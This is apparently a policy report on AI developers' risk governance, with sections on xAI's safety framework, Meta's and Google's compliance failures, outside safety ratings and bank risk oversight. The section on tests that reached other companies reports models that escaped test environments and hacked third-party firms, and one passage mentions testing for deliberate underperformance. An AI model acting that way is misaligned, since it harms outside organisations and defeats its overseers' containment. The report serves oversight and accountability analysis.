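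Musk gave a different explanation for some of the departures from xAI in this period, saying they were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. A former employee quoted in the article says the company had "zero safety whatsoever", which is hard to reconcile with the filters and tests that xAI describes. Many of these sources are anonymous and some had fallen out with the company, but they broadly agree that managers received warnings and that Musk wanted fewer restrictions.

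In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, former engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). A month before the firing, xAI had promised that employees could report breaches of its safety framework anonymously and without retaliation. That promise might not cover a general complaint that the company neglected safety, and no court has decided whether Kim's account is true.

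If the reports are accurate, better escalation would have changed little, because the warnings had already reached managers. Change control would not necessarily have stopped the feature either, because the owner could have approved it and had his approval properly logged.

An owner can reasonably claim the right to make some of these choices. Whether a chatbot should be rude, or make lawful sexual material for adults, is partly a matter of taste, and it isn't obvious that a risk officer should have the final say. That argument doesn't cover sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, though nothing in these accounts shows that Musk asked for those. A reviewer with the power to delay the image tool until it reliably refused requests for such images could have prevented much of the harm and still left Musk free to offer adult content. But the reviewer would have had to keep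 that power when Musk grew impatient, and a team of two or three could hardly have tested the tool thoroughly.

### A safety framework without numbers

In February 2025, xAI published a draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025) and promised an updated version within three months. The draft applied only to models not yet in development. The final version is dated 20 August, more than three months late. In the meantime, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the report on tests and risks that developers usually publish with a new model. Nolan (2025) reports that the company said it had tested the model internally but gave no details.

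xAI revised the framework in December 2025 to comply with a new California law, and again in June 2026.

| Version | Numerical limits for release | Who watches the risks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Blank, with examples | A planned owner each for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control |
| August 2025 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions; lies in fewer than half of the cases in an honesty test | Risk owners, with no areas specified |
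| December 2025 | The same | Risk owners, who also audit whether the company follows the framework |
| June 2026 | None | Risk owners, with legal and compliance reviews |

The honesty limit was lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, but an outsider could check whether a model met it. In the current version, xAI promises to release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", and that judgment is much harder to dispute. Another fault in the December arrangement was that xAI assigned the auditing to the risk owners, whose work an internal auditor is supposed to check.

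The June version improves on its predecessors in some respects. xAI now commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year, covers large-scale manipulation and lists warnings from employees among the ways it detects incidents. The new version still counts system prompts as a safeguard but has no rule on who may change them, which is surprising after the events of 2025. Releasing an updated model may trigger a new evaluation, but it is unclear whether rewriting an existing model's system prompt would.

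### After the move to SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June, according to *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026). The purchase did not end xAI's duties. The June framework is in the name of xAI LLC, which now trades as SpaceXAI. In August, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) named "SpacexAI LLC" as the provider responsible in the EU. *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) reports that SpaceX's share filing also told investors about legal and regulatory risks from Grok.

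The first model released after the share sale, Grok 4.5, came out on 8 July (Axios, 2026). Its safety documentation was late again, though by much less than before. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the release. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that the release may have broken California's law on transparency documents, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade.

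xAI says in *Trust & Safety* that it runs safety evaluations from the start of training through to release and publishes detailed model cards for its frontier models. The Grok 4.5 card supports part of this. SpaceXAI reports that, when testers tried to trick the model, it complied with 0.73% of requests it should have refused, and that it complied with none of the test requests for child abuse material. The company published a card for Grok 4.6 in August.

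These results apply to the model as SpaceXAI tested it. When the Grok 4.5 card came out, the company had not yet added the model to X but planned to. Different instructions on X, or later edits to them, could change how often the model refuses. Given Grok's history, staff would need to repeat the tests with the instructions used on X, and again after any substantial change to them.

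## Meta and Google: what large legal and compliance departments did and did not prevent

For most of 2025, xAI's safety team for Grok reportedly had two or three members. Meta and Google have been listed companies for well over a decade, and pressure from regulators and lawsuits has led both to build large legal and compliance departments. If weak departments explain most of the failures at younger developers, Meta and Google should have avoided similar failures.

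### Meta's privacy programme

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, settled with Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021). The FTC later accused the company of breaking that settlement by deceiving users about who could see their data. In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and accept new restrictions for 20 years.

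The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Meta's staff to review every new or changed product before launch for risks to users' personal information. They must record whether they approved it, attached conditions or rejected it. When the risk is material, as with anything aimed at minors, they must also list the known safeguards the company did not adopt and explain why.

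Under the order, a committee of independent directors must approve the programme's compliance officers, and only that committee can remove them, so Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cannot dismiss them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has no such protection. Zuckerberg and the officers must each certify every quarter that the programme complies with the order, and a false certificate exposes them to civil and criminal penalties. An outside assessor tests the programme every two years without relying mainly on what managers say, and meets the directors each quarter without managers present.

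The first assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, reported on the six months to April 2021. It found that the foundations were in place but that "substantial additional work" was necessary. In May 2023 the FTC relied on that report in its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*. The FTC said it had reason to believe that Meta had failed to establish an effective programme, and proposed to bar new products until the assessor confirmed that no material gaps remained. The FTC blacked out most of the details, so outsiders can't judge how serious the gaps were. A report on a programme's first six months is also weak evidence of how well it works now. Meta replied that it had cooperated extensively and that the FTC had acted after nearly a year of silence. In April 2026 Meta was still asking a court to stop the FTC from reopening the order, according to MLex's *US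 asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

Even a perfect programme of this kind would not address many dangers, because the order is about personal information. A reviewer who followed the order would have to check what data a chatbot collects from a child, but not what the chatbot says to the child.

### Automating the reviews

Meta also reviews products for other dangers, such as harm to minors and the spread of false information. Until 2025, human reviewers did almost all of this work, and product teams needed their approval before releasing a change to billions of users. Citing internal documents, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision that lists the risks and what to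 do about them. The team then confirms for itself that it has met the requirements. Humans still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people, subjects few people would call low-risk.

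In three lines model terms, Meta was moving decisions from the second line to the first. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch products.

The case for automation is reasonable. Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year, and its experts used to spend hours on standard forms. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, argues in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI can find problems while engineers are still writing the code, and that experts can then concentrate on the hard cases. Protti says that in most cases AI makes a first pass and experts check its work. That would be much safer than letting product teams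 approve their own work, but the benefit depends on how thoroughly the experts check. Meta cut its risk staff in October 2025, by more than 100 people according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, gives no number.

Audits of the automated decisions would find common errors more easily than rare, serious ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that Meta automates 27,000 reviews a year and that 27 of them wrongly clear a serious danger. An auditor who checks 500 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them. The auditor would use the same time better by checking every decision on products for children.

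### The chatbot rules

Human review had failed too. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* recounts that, according to the rulebook, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the chief ethicist. The rules did forbid a chatbot from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so the people who wrote them had thought about the danger and still permitted romantic talk.

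Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit sexualised role play between adults and minors. Whether or not he is right, the episode does not suggest that Meta had too few lawyers. If he is right, several departments approved a rulebook that contradicted company policy, although comparing new rules with existing ones is basic compliance work. If he is wrong, the departments understood the rule and accepted it.

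The departments that approved the rule may each have asked a narrow question, without anyone deciding whether a chatbot should flirt with a child at all. A lawyer would naturally ask whether a statute forbids the conversation, and an engineer would ask whether contractors can apply the rule consistently. A stronger review process would have meant giving one person responsibility for children's safety and the power to refuse approval, rather than adding more approvers.

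The rules also did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing a meeting. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, which reprints the investigation, describes the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man whose mind had declined after a stroke. A Meta chatbot repeatedly told him that it was real and gave him an address. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to visit it, and he died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death. A reviewer who had considered how a confused person might use the chatbot could have spotted this gap by reading the rules.

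Pressure from Zuckerberg may explain more than the reviewers' competence does. Two people told Reuters that in 2024 he scolded managers for releasing digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. DZRH reports that New Mexico, through a lawsuit against Meta, obtained internal messages in which safety staff objected to building chatbots for companionship, including romantic and sexual interactions. One employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of AI had refused, citing a "Mark decision". Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors. The filing cites nothing that Zuckerberg wrote, and Meta accuses the state of "cherry picking".

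If the messages are representative, the safety staff noticed the danger and told the managers who could act on it, so better escalation would have helped little.

### What happened to a successful fraud team

Meta's handling of fraudulent advertising allows a comparison of results with and without a strong internal team, although the case isn't mainly about AI. In 2024 Meta's staff calculated that about 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A specialist team cut the share to 9% in the second half of that year. After what an internal document calls "follow-up from Zuck", the company asked the team to pause its work. Meta disbanded the team, and by the middle of 2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

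Stone says that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, which may have contributed to the rise. Still, judging by the figures, the team seems to have prevented a good deal of fraud, and Meta shut it down anyway.

Other documents in the Reuters investigation show how legal advice can make it look profitable to let a harm continue. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion over scam advertisements. It was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with higher legal risk, so a year's revenue from them was seven times the largest penalty it expected. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take steps that would cost more than 0.15% of company revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Stone said that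 this figure was not a hard limit and disputed that Meta acts only when regulators force it to. If the documents are accurate, Meta's staff had measured both the harm and the legal risk, and their figures gave managers a financial reason to move slowly.

### Legal privilege and written warnings

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold from a court confidential communications with its lawyers made to obtain legal advice. This makes an engineer more likely to tell a lawyer that a product may be illegal, and the lawyer can then press for a change. Privilege covers the communication but not the underlying facts. If a test shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm, the company can't hide the result by emailing it to a lawyer, though it may be able to withhold the lawyer's advice. Privilege also does not apply when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud.

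The boundary between facts and legal advice is often unclear, and a company can exploit that by involving lawyers in ordinary research. The FTC's order entitles Meta's assessor, whose job is to find gaps, to all relevant material except where Meta has a reasonable claim of privilege. The assessor may therefore never see a study that researchers conduct at a lawyer's request.

Companies have good reason to fear that their own documents will be used against them in court. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of a state consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million, after a six-week trial in which the state used Meta's internal documents (Fortune, 2026). A written warning that managers ignored is especially damaging because it helps prove that the company knew about the problem.

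A simple calculation shows when this fear discourages warnings. Suppose that fixing a problem would save a company $10 million, while an ignored memo about it would add $5 million to the company's expected legal costs. If *q* is the chance that a memo leads to a fix, writing it saves the company money when

*q* × 10 > (1 − *q*) × 5,

which means when *q* is greater than one third. These figures are invented. At a company that acts on one warning in five, a lawyer who considered only the company's money would tell staff not to write the memo. At a company that acts on half of them, the same lawyer would encourage it. The calculation also leaves out the harm to users, which may be much larger than either sum.

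In September 2025, The Washington Post reported that current and former Meta employees had given documents to Congress and alleged that lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. They said Meta tightened its control over research after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research in 2021. They also said the company suggested that researchers involve lawyers so that legal privilege would protect their work, and that they avoid words such as "illegal". One researcher, Jason Sattizahn, said a manager had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a German teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother.

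Meta called this a false narrative stitched together from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. Those approvals show Meta did not stop such research altogether, but they don't rebut the allegation that lawyers changed what researchers wrote. On the deleted interview, Meta said privacy rules require a company to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Even if the law required that, a manager could have kept an anonymous note of the danger and sent it to the people responsible for the product.

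A separate court case gave the general allegation some support. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia Superior Court ruled that, under the crime-fraud exception, attorney-client privilege did not protect certain exchanges in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to limit or remove findings about harm to teenagers. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings.

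Google's lawyers have faced similar criticism. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and he criticised the company for trying to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had let employees' chat messages delete automatically after a day and had trained staff to copy lawyers into sensitive emails, often when they had no real need for legal advice. The case was about competition, so it isn't evidence of how Google's AI safety staff work.

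In these examples, more lawyers could make safety worse by weakening the written record that everyone else depends on. A company can reduce this problem by having engineers record test results and dangers in the risk register and lawyers give their advice in a separate document. The register would then stay open to auditors and to the directors, who have a legal duty of oversight.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

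Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and opened it to all users of its Gemini app within a week. It published the model's first safety report on 16 April, 22 days after the release. That version was six pages long and did not mention Google's safety framework. Google published a fuller version near the end of the month.

In July 2023 Google made a set of voluntary promises to the US government. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text for a second group of companies, repeats the promise to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". The promise sets no deadline, so a lawyer could argue that a report published three weeks after release still satisfied it, though a report is most useful before millions of people start using the model.

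Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available. It published the report before general availability, which came in June. The explanation is still weak, because anyone could already use the model. It also didn't fit Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was generally available but had no report when TechCrunch asked in early April. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking other promises it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

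Google said it had tested the model before release, and the delay in publishing the report is not evidence that the model was dangerous. No one had failed to pass on a warning, since Google's managers almost certainly knew they had not published a report. A compliance officer could have prevented the delay with a rule that no model be released to the public, under any label, before its report is published. Google would then have had to launch later or finish the report sooner, and in a close race with OpenAI it may not have wanted to do either.

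Google has since become more forthcoming. It published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model in November 2025. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about ten pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse alone, which is longer than the entire first Gemini 2.5 Pro report. It also has sections on independent outside testing and on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms in them.

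### Tests that reached other companies

On 5 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Meta revealed that one of its models had hacked another organisation during testing (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). Meta said in a statement that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" (quoted in Reuters, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). It said the model had internet access because of a mistake by its evaluation partner (Moon, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, 2026).

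Google's incident happened earlier, in May 2026, but became public later. Gemini reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and hacked into three companies. Google confirmed this in September, after an investigation by The Wall Street Journal, according to *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* (Schoon, 2026). Here too, a testing partner had set up the environment incorrectly, according to *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026).

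Supervising contractors is an ordinary compliance task. The FTC's order already requires Meta to choose suppliers that can protect personal information and to bind them by contract to do so. Either company could have supervised its test contractors in a similar way. Before each run, the contractor would have tried to open an outside website from inside the test environment, and the developer would have repeated the attempt. This check takes minutes and would probably have exposed a simple configuration mistake. It would have been less useful at OpenAI, where the agents found unknown flaws in software they were allowed to use.

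i24NEWS's *Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the incidents highlighted the importance of training powerful models to behave responsibly. A better-behaved model might not have accessed the three companies' systems even with an open connection. But Google could have checked the connection in May, whereas nobody yet knows how to train a model to behave responsibly in every test.

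The delay in disclosure may have mattered beyond Google. If the company understood in May what Gemini had done, a prompt public warning would have reached OpenAI before its staff resumed testing in early July. Fear of lawsuits gives a company a reason to stay quiet about such an incident, even when competitors running similar tests could learn from it.

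## What outside ratings and surveys show about developers' risk management

Public scandals don't show the accidents that companies quietly prevent. Two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, avoid this problem by asking many developers the same questions.

Anthropic, a much younger company than Meta or Google, scored higher than both on SaferAI's measure of risk governance, which covers who is responsible for a company's risks, who challenges those people, who audits the work and who oversees it all. Anthropic scored 49%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, 11%. Either the large legal and compliance departments at Meta and Google do little work on the dangers of frontier AI, or the two companies leave that work out of the documents that SaferAI reads.

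### How the raters reach their scores

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they know best, using their own judgment to weight the indicators. The Institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across the domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. Small differences between letter grades mean little, since OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C on the scorecard and a C+ in the accompanying text.

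The overall grade is a poor guide to risk management because it also reflects matters such as user privacy, watermarks and military contracts. The "Governance and Accountability" domain isn't much better, since it covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. One of the four indicators in the "Safety Frameworks" domain covers risk officers, auditors and board oversight. The Institute does not publish a separate grade for that indicator, but for the domain as a whole Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

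SaferAI publishes marks for individual items. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) marks twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. A company gets 0% for a criterion its framework doesn't mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers gave the first marks, and two more checked them for consistency.

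The criteria come from Campos and colleagues, who adapted them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. The median company scored 18% overall, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%.

### Anthropic's marks, item by item

SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company substantially revised in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's newest index has more recent evidence but doesn't score individual items, so the 2025 scores are useful mainly as a baseline. Institute staff also published a 2025 score sheet that uses the same governance criteria, shows their weights, and gives the four items below the same scores as SaferAI.

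| Item | Share of governance score | 2025 mark | Evidence in the 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 3.3% | 75% | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions and oversees resources |
| Central risk function | 3.3% | 0% | No such team listed |
| Internal audit | 10% | 25% | A yearly outside check of procedures |
| Board risk committee | 10% | 25% | The board hears of decisions and must approve some reports |

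Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies with a dedicated executive risk officer. It did not get full marks for this, partly because Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer makes decisions or advises the people who do. It got no credit for a central risk function because its policy described no team that coordinates all the work on AI risk. It earned some credit for internal audit because it planned independent checks and internal compliance reviews, though it had no audit department. The board received reports and approved changes to the policy, but had no committee devoted to risk.

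Multiplying each mark by its share gives the points that each item adds to the governance score:

(3.3 × 0.75) + (3.3 × 0) + (10 × 0.25) + (10 × 0.25) ≈ 7.5.

Anthropic earned only 28% of the almost 27 points available for the four items. Most of its 48% on the Institute's sheet came from other items, such as its rules for release decisions, its outside reviews and its protection for staff who report problems. So even the best-rated company was weak in the functions that banks and other older industries rely on.

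The weights also give a company that cares mainly about its ranking little reason to fix this. A perfect internal audit department would have raised Anthropic's governance score by 7.5 points, but its overall SaferAI score by less than two, because governance is a quarter of the total. Rewriting a few paragraphs could raise the overall score by as much.

The 2026 evidence suggests that these four marks would not have changed much. The directors now have a larger role because they must approve some risk reports, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether they could veto other decisions. The institute also listed no internal auditors.

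### What most developers leave out

Among the twelve companies, the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven got zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest on audit, at 50%, because it places its framework under its ordinary internal audit. Microsoft did not make clear whether those auditors would examine the risks from its models or only the paperwork. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, described a board committee with clear responsibility for AI risk.

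The companies were better at describing how they decide whether to release a model, and nine of the twelve scored at least 50% for this. Most had written down how the decision gets made, but few had appointed anyone outside the chain of command to check it. OpenAI's directors also lacked such a person in 2023.

Stelling and colleagues offer some evidence on whether immature science is to blame. They calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the highest-scoring company on every criterion.

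| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% | 55 points |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% | 11 points |

In risk analysis, even a hypothetical company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score poorly. None of the twelve has expressed the risk it will accept as a probability multiplied by a severity, and the methods for doing so may not exist yet. For most of the governance criteria, at least one company has already promised what the raters want. Stelling and colleagues suggest that closing the first gap may require new methods, while closing the second requires companies to adopt what others already do. Ziosi and colleagues, from an Oxford-led group that compared safety frameworks with general risk-management standards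 in 2025, draw a similar distinction in their 2026 list of open problems.

Some of the highest governance marks went to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, so the governance ceiling partly reflects SaferAI's own advice. Removing G42 lowers that ceiling from 75% to about 70%, using the weights on the Institute's 2025 sheet. The gap is still very large, so the conclusion still holds.

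A second doubt, which is harder to remove, is that G42 and Naver don't train models as advanced as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and a company that never expects to handle a dangerous model can promise almost anything. The ceiling shows that someone was willing to write these commitments down, but a leading developer might not be able to keep them during a close race.

By 2026 some leading developers had provided a few missing details about their risk management. In late 2025, Future of Life Institute staff couldn't tell which of Meta's leaders would decide whether to release a model. In April 2026 Meta named its Chief AI Officer as the person who approves models and said a Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the assessments. But the Chief AI Officer also supervises the director and controls the director's resources, so a director who objects to a release has to persuade their own boss.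 Meta's framework still describes no internal or external audit.

The Institute advised Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer, arrange independent audits and make clear who decides, because outsiders cannot tell which body could stop a release that executives wanted. It advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that reviews safety reports.

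That last recommendation is debatable, because Campos and colleagues think advisers should stay out of the final decision. If OpenAI's leaders could never overrule the group, its members would in effect decide on releases, and OpenAI would need someone else to challenge them. OpenAI could instead send every disagreement between the group and the leaders to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can already reverse a decision. The raters agree that most developers lack independent challenge, but they don't fully agree on how to provide it.

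### The argument for internal auditors

Schuett makes a fuller case for internal audit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). Executives may not realise that a control has stopped working, and an auditor can find such failures and report them to the board. Worried employees can also approach the auditor without going through their own managers.

Schuett concedes that audits slow people down, that senior managers may win the auditors over, and that auditors can only find faults they are competent to recognise. The last problem is especially serious at an AI company, because someone trained to audit expense claims could confirm that a safety test took place without noticing that it was far too easy.

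In 2023, Schuett and six colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what the leading developers should do. Of the 51 who replied, 86% (about 44 people) agreed that developers should have an internal audit team. Support among all 92 could be anywhere from 48% to 92%, depending on the views of the 41 who didn't reply.

The result is less striking beside the rest of the survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 proposals, and 98% supported measures such as assessing risks before release. People who are asked only whether a precaution is a good idea will usually say yes. The respondents did not have to choose between hiring ten auditors and hiring ten more safety researchers, which is closer to the choice a company faces. The survey shows that internal audit was an uncontroversial idea among specialists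 three years ago, so ignorance is unlikely to explain its absence today.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, published by Gomez and co-authors in December 2025, proposes that auditors look at three levels: the model, the system around it, and the company's governance. In the earlier cases, an auditor at the model level could check whether Anthropic's testers had used basic methods for bringing out the model's full ability. At the system level, the auditor could check whether the bioweapon filters were running. At the governance level, the auditor could compare what OpenAI's chief executive told the directors about safety approvals with the safety board's records.

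Gomez and co-authors also compare ways of staffing the work. A company's own employees know its systems well but depend on it for their careers. An outside firm is more independent but may take months to understand the systems, and every outsider with access adds a risk of leaks. A mixed team can bring in specialists for the technical questions while permanent staff follow up on the answers. Whoever does the work would report to the board, normally through its audit committee.

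If a fault can begin at any time between two audits, and an audit always finds it, the fault lasts on average for half the interval, which is six months with yearly audits and about six weeks with quarterly ones. Anthropic's contractors had 133 million exchanges with the filters off over eleven months, or about 12 million a month. With quarterly audits of those filters, the expected number would have been about 18 million. An automatic daily check would have reduced it further, so auditors should spend much of their time making sure that such checks exist and work.

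The design meets most resistance over auditors' access to evidence. Auditors can't judge a safety test from its summary, so they need the records of how staff ran it, the incident logs and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. They would rarely need a copy of the model, so a company can limit the risk of theft without withholding this evidence. Legal privilege is a bigger obstacle, and may also be one for the outside assessor of Meta's privacy programme.

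### Whether good documents mean good practice

The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues warn that they may underrate companies that do careful work but publish little, and overrate companies that make detailed promises and break them.

Google's ratings show how much a mark can depend on the wording of a company's framework. An early 2025 version of Google's framework named three internal councils that might review its response to a dangerous model. The Institute's 2025 sheet gave Google 90% for having a committee that advises managers on risk. In September 2025 Google replaced the names with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues lowered its mark. Google may have kept the councils or disbanded them. Its 11% for governance is therefore good evidence that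 it tells the public little about who checks its models, but much weaker evidence that nobody checks them.

The Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had whistleblowing records inconsistent with their policies. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. The leading companies offered several ways to report a concern but scored at or near zero on standards for investigating it, so employees had no assurance that a competent person would examine their reports.

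Documents also go out of date. The 2026 index judged xAI on its August 2025 framework, although xAI had revised it that December. The Institute listed Preparedness among OpenAI's safety teams in the month that, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI closed it. Companies can later withdraw the promises that earned them their marks. The reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them.

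The choice of weights can change which company ranks first. Half of the oversight mark on the Future of Life Institute sheet is for a board committee on risk, and half is for another body outside the board. OpenAI scored 90% and 0% on these items, while Anthropic, which has a trust outside its board, scored 25% and 75%. On the published weights, Anthropic led on governance by 48% to 38%. If the raters had counted only the board committee, OpenAI would have led by 47% to 43%. Both choices are defensible, so the order of the top two is weak evidence of which company is better run. The gap between those two and Google, Meta and xAI, which scored between 15% and 23% on the same sheet, depends less on the weights.

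The two ratings are also less independent than they look. Three of the six people who wrote SaferAI's assessment had helped write the standard it applies. The Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and draws on the evidence SaferAI collected, though its own panel decides the grades. Robert Trager, one of the panel's seven members, is also an author of the Oxford list of open problems, as are two of SaferAI's assessors. Such overlap isn't improper in a small field, but it means the ratings' shared finding that developers lack auditors and risk officers partly reflects one group's view of what a developer ought to have.

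Neither organisation has tested whether companies with higher scores have fewer accidents. Stelling and colleagues write that closing the gap to the peer ceiling could make AI substantially safer, but this assumes that a better framework goes with lower risk. They leave it to future researchers to compare what companies promise with what they do.

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, the four highest-rated companies in the July index, all reached other organisations' systems during testing. The comparison is rough, but a high rating evidently did not mean that a company could contain its agents. This doesn't show that good governance causes escapes, because these companies also build some of the most capable models, run many dangerous tests and may be more willing to admit what went wrong.

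Differences in reporting could make a careful developer look worse than a careless one. Suppose a careful developer has four escapes in a year, finds them all and publishes them, while a careless one has ten but notices and publishes only two. The public would see twice as many escapes at the careful company, and a study based on published incidents would suggest that better risk management makes AI more dangerous. To avoid this, researchers would need risk-management scores recorded before the incidents, the number of tests each company ran, and an outside search for escapes the companies had missed. They would probably also need several years of data, because only five leading developers publish frameworks.

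## Banks: independent risk officers and what they achieve

Researchers can check whether the banks with the strongest risk departments before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 lost less during it. Dozens of large banks publish accounts, many have had chief risk officers since the 1990s, and the crisis put them all under strain at the same time. A comparison like this isn't yet possible for AI developers.

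### What a large bank must have

According to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires a large bank's board to have a separate risk committee with an independent chair. The committee must meet at least quarterly, all its members must understand risk management, and at least one must be an expert. The largest banks also need a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the committee.

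In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank must have a risk committee to $50 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also supervises banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's stricter standards, including a requirement to have a chief risk officer, applied only to banks with at least $100 billion in assets.

A bank's board sets limits on risk, such as the largest loss it will accept if interest rates rise by two percentage points. Risk staff who are independent of the lenders and traders measure whether the bank is within its limits, and internal auditors check whether the whole arrangement works.

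Those measurements depend on mathematical models, which turn data into estimates such as the chance that a borrower will default. A faulty model can make a dangerous position look safe, so banks have people other than the developers check the models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other regulators on 17 April 2026, calls this "effective challenge". These reviewers need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the company to get the model changed.

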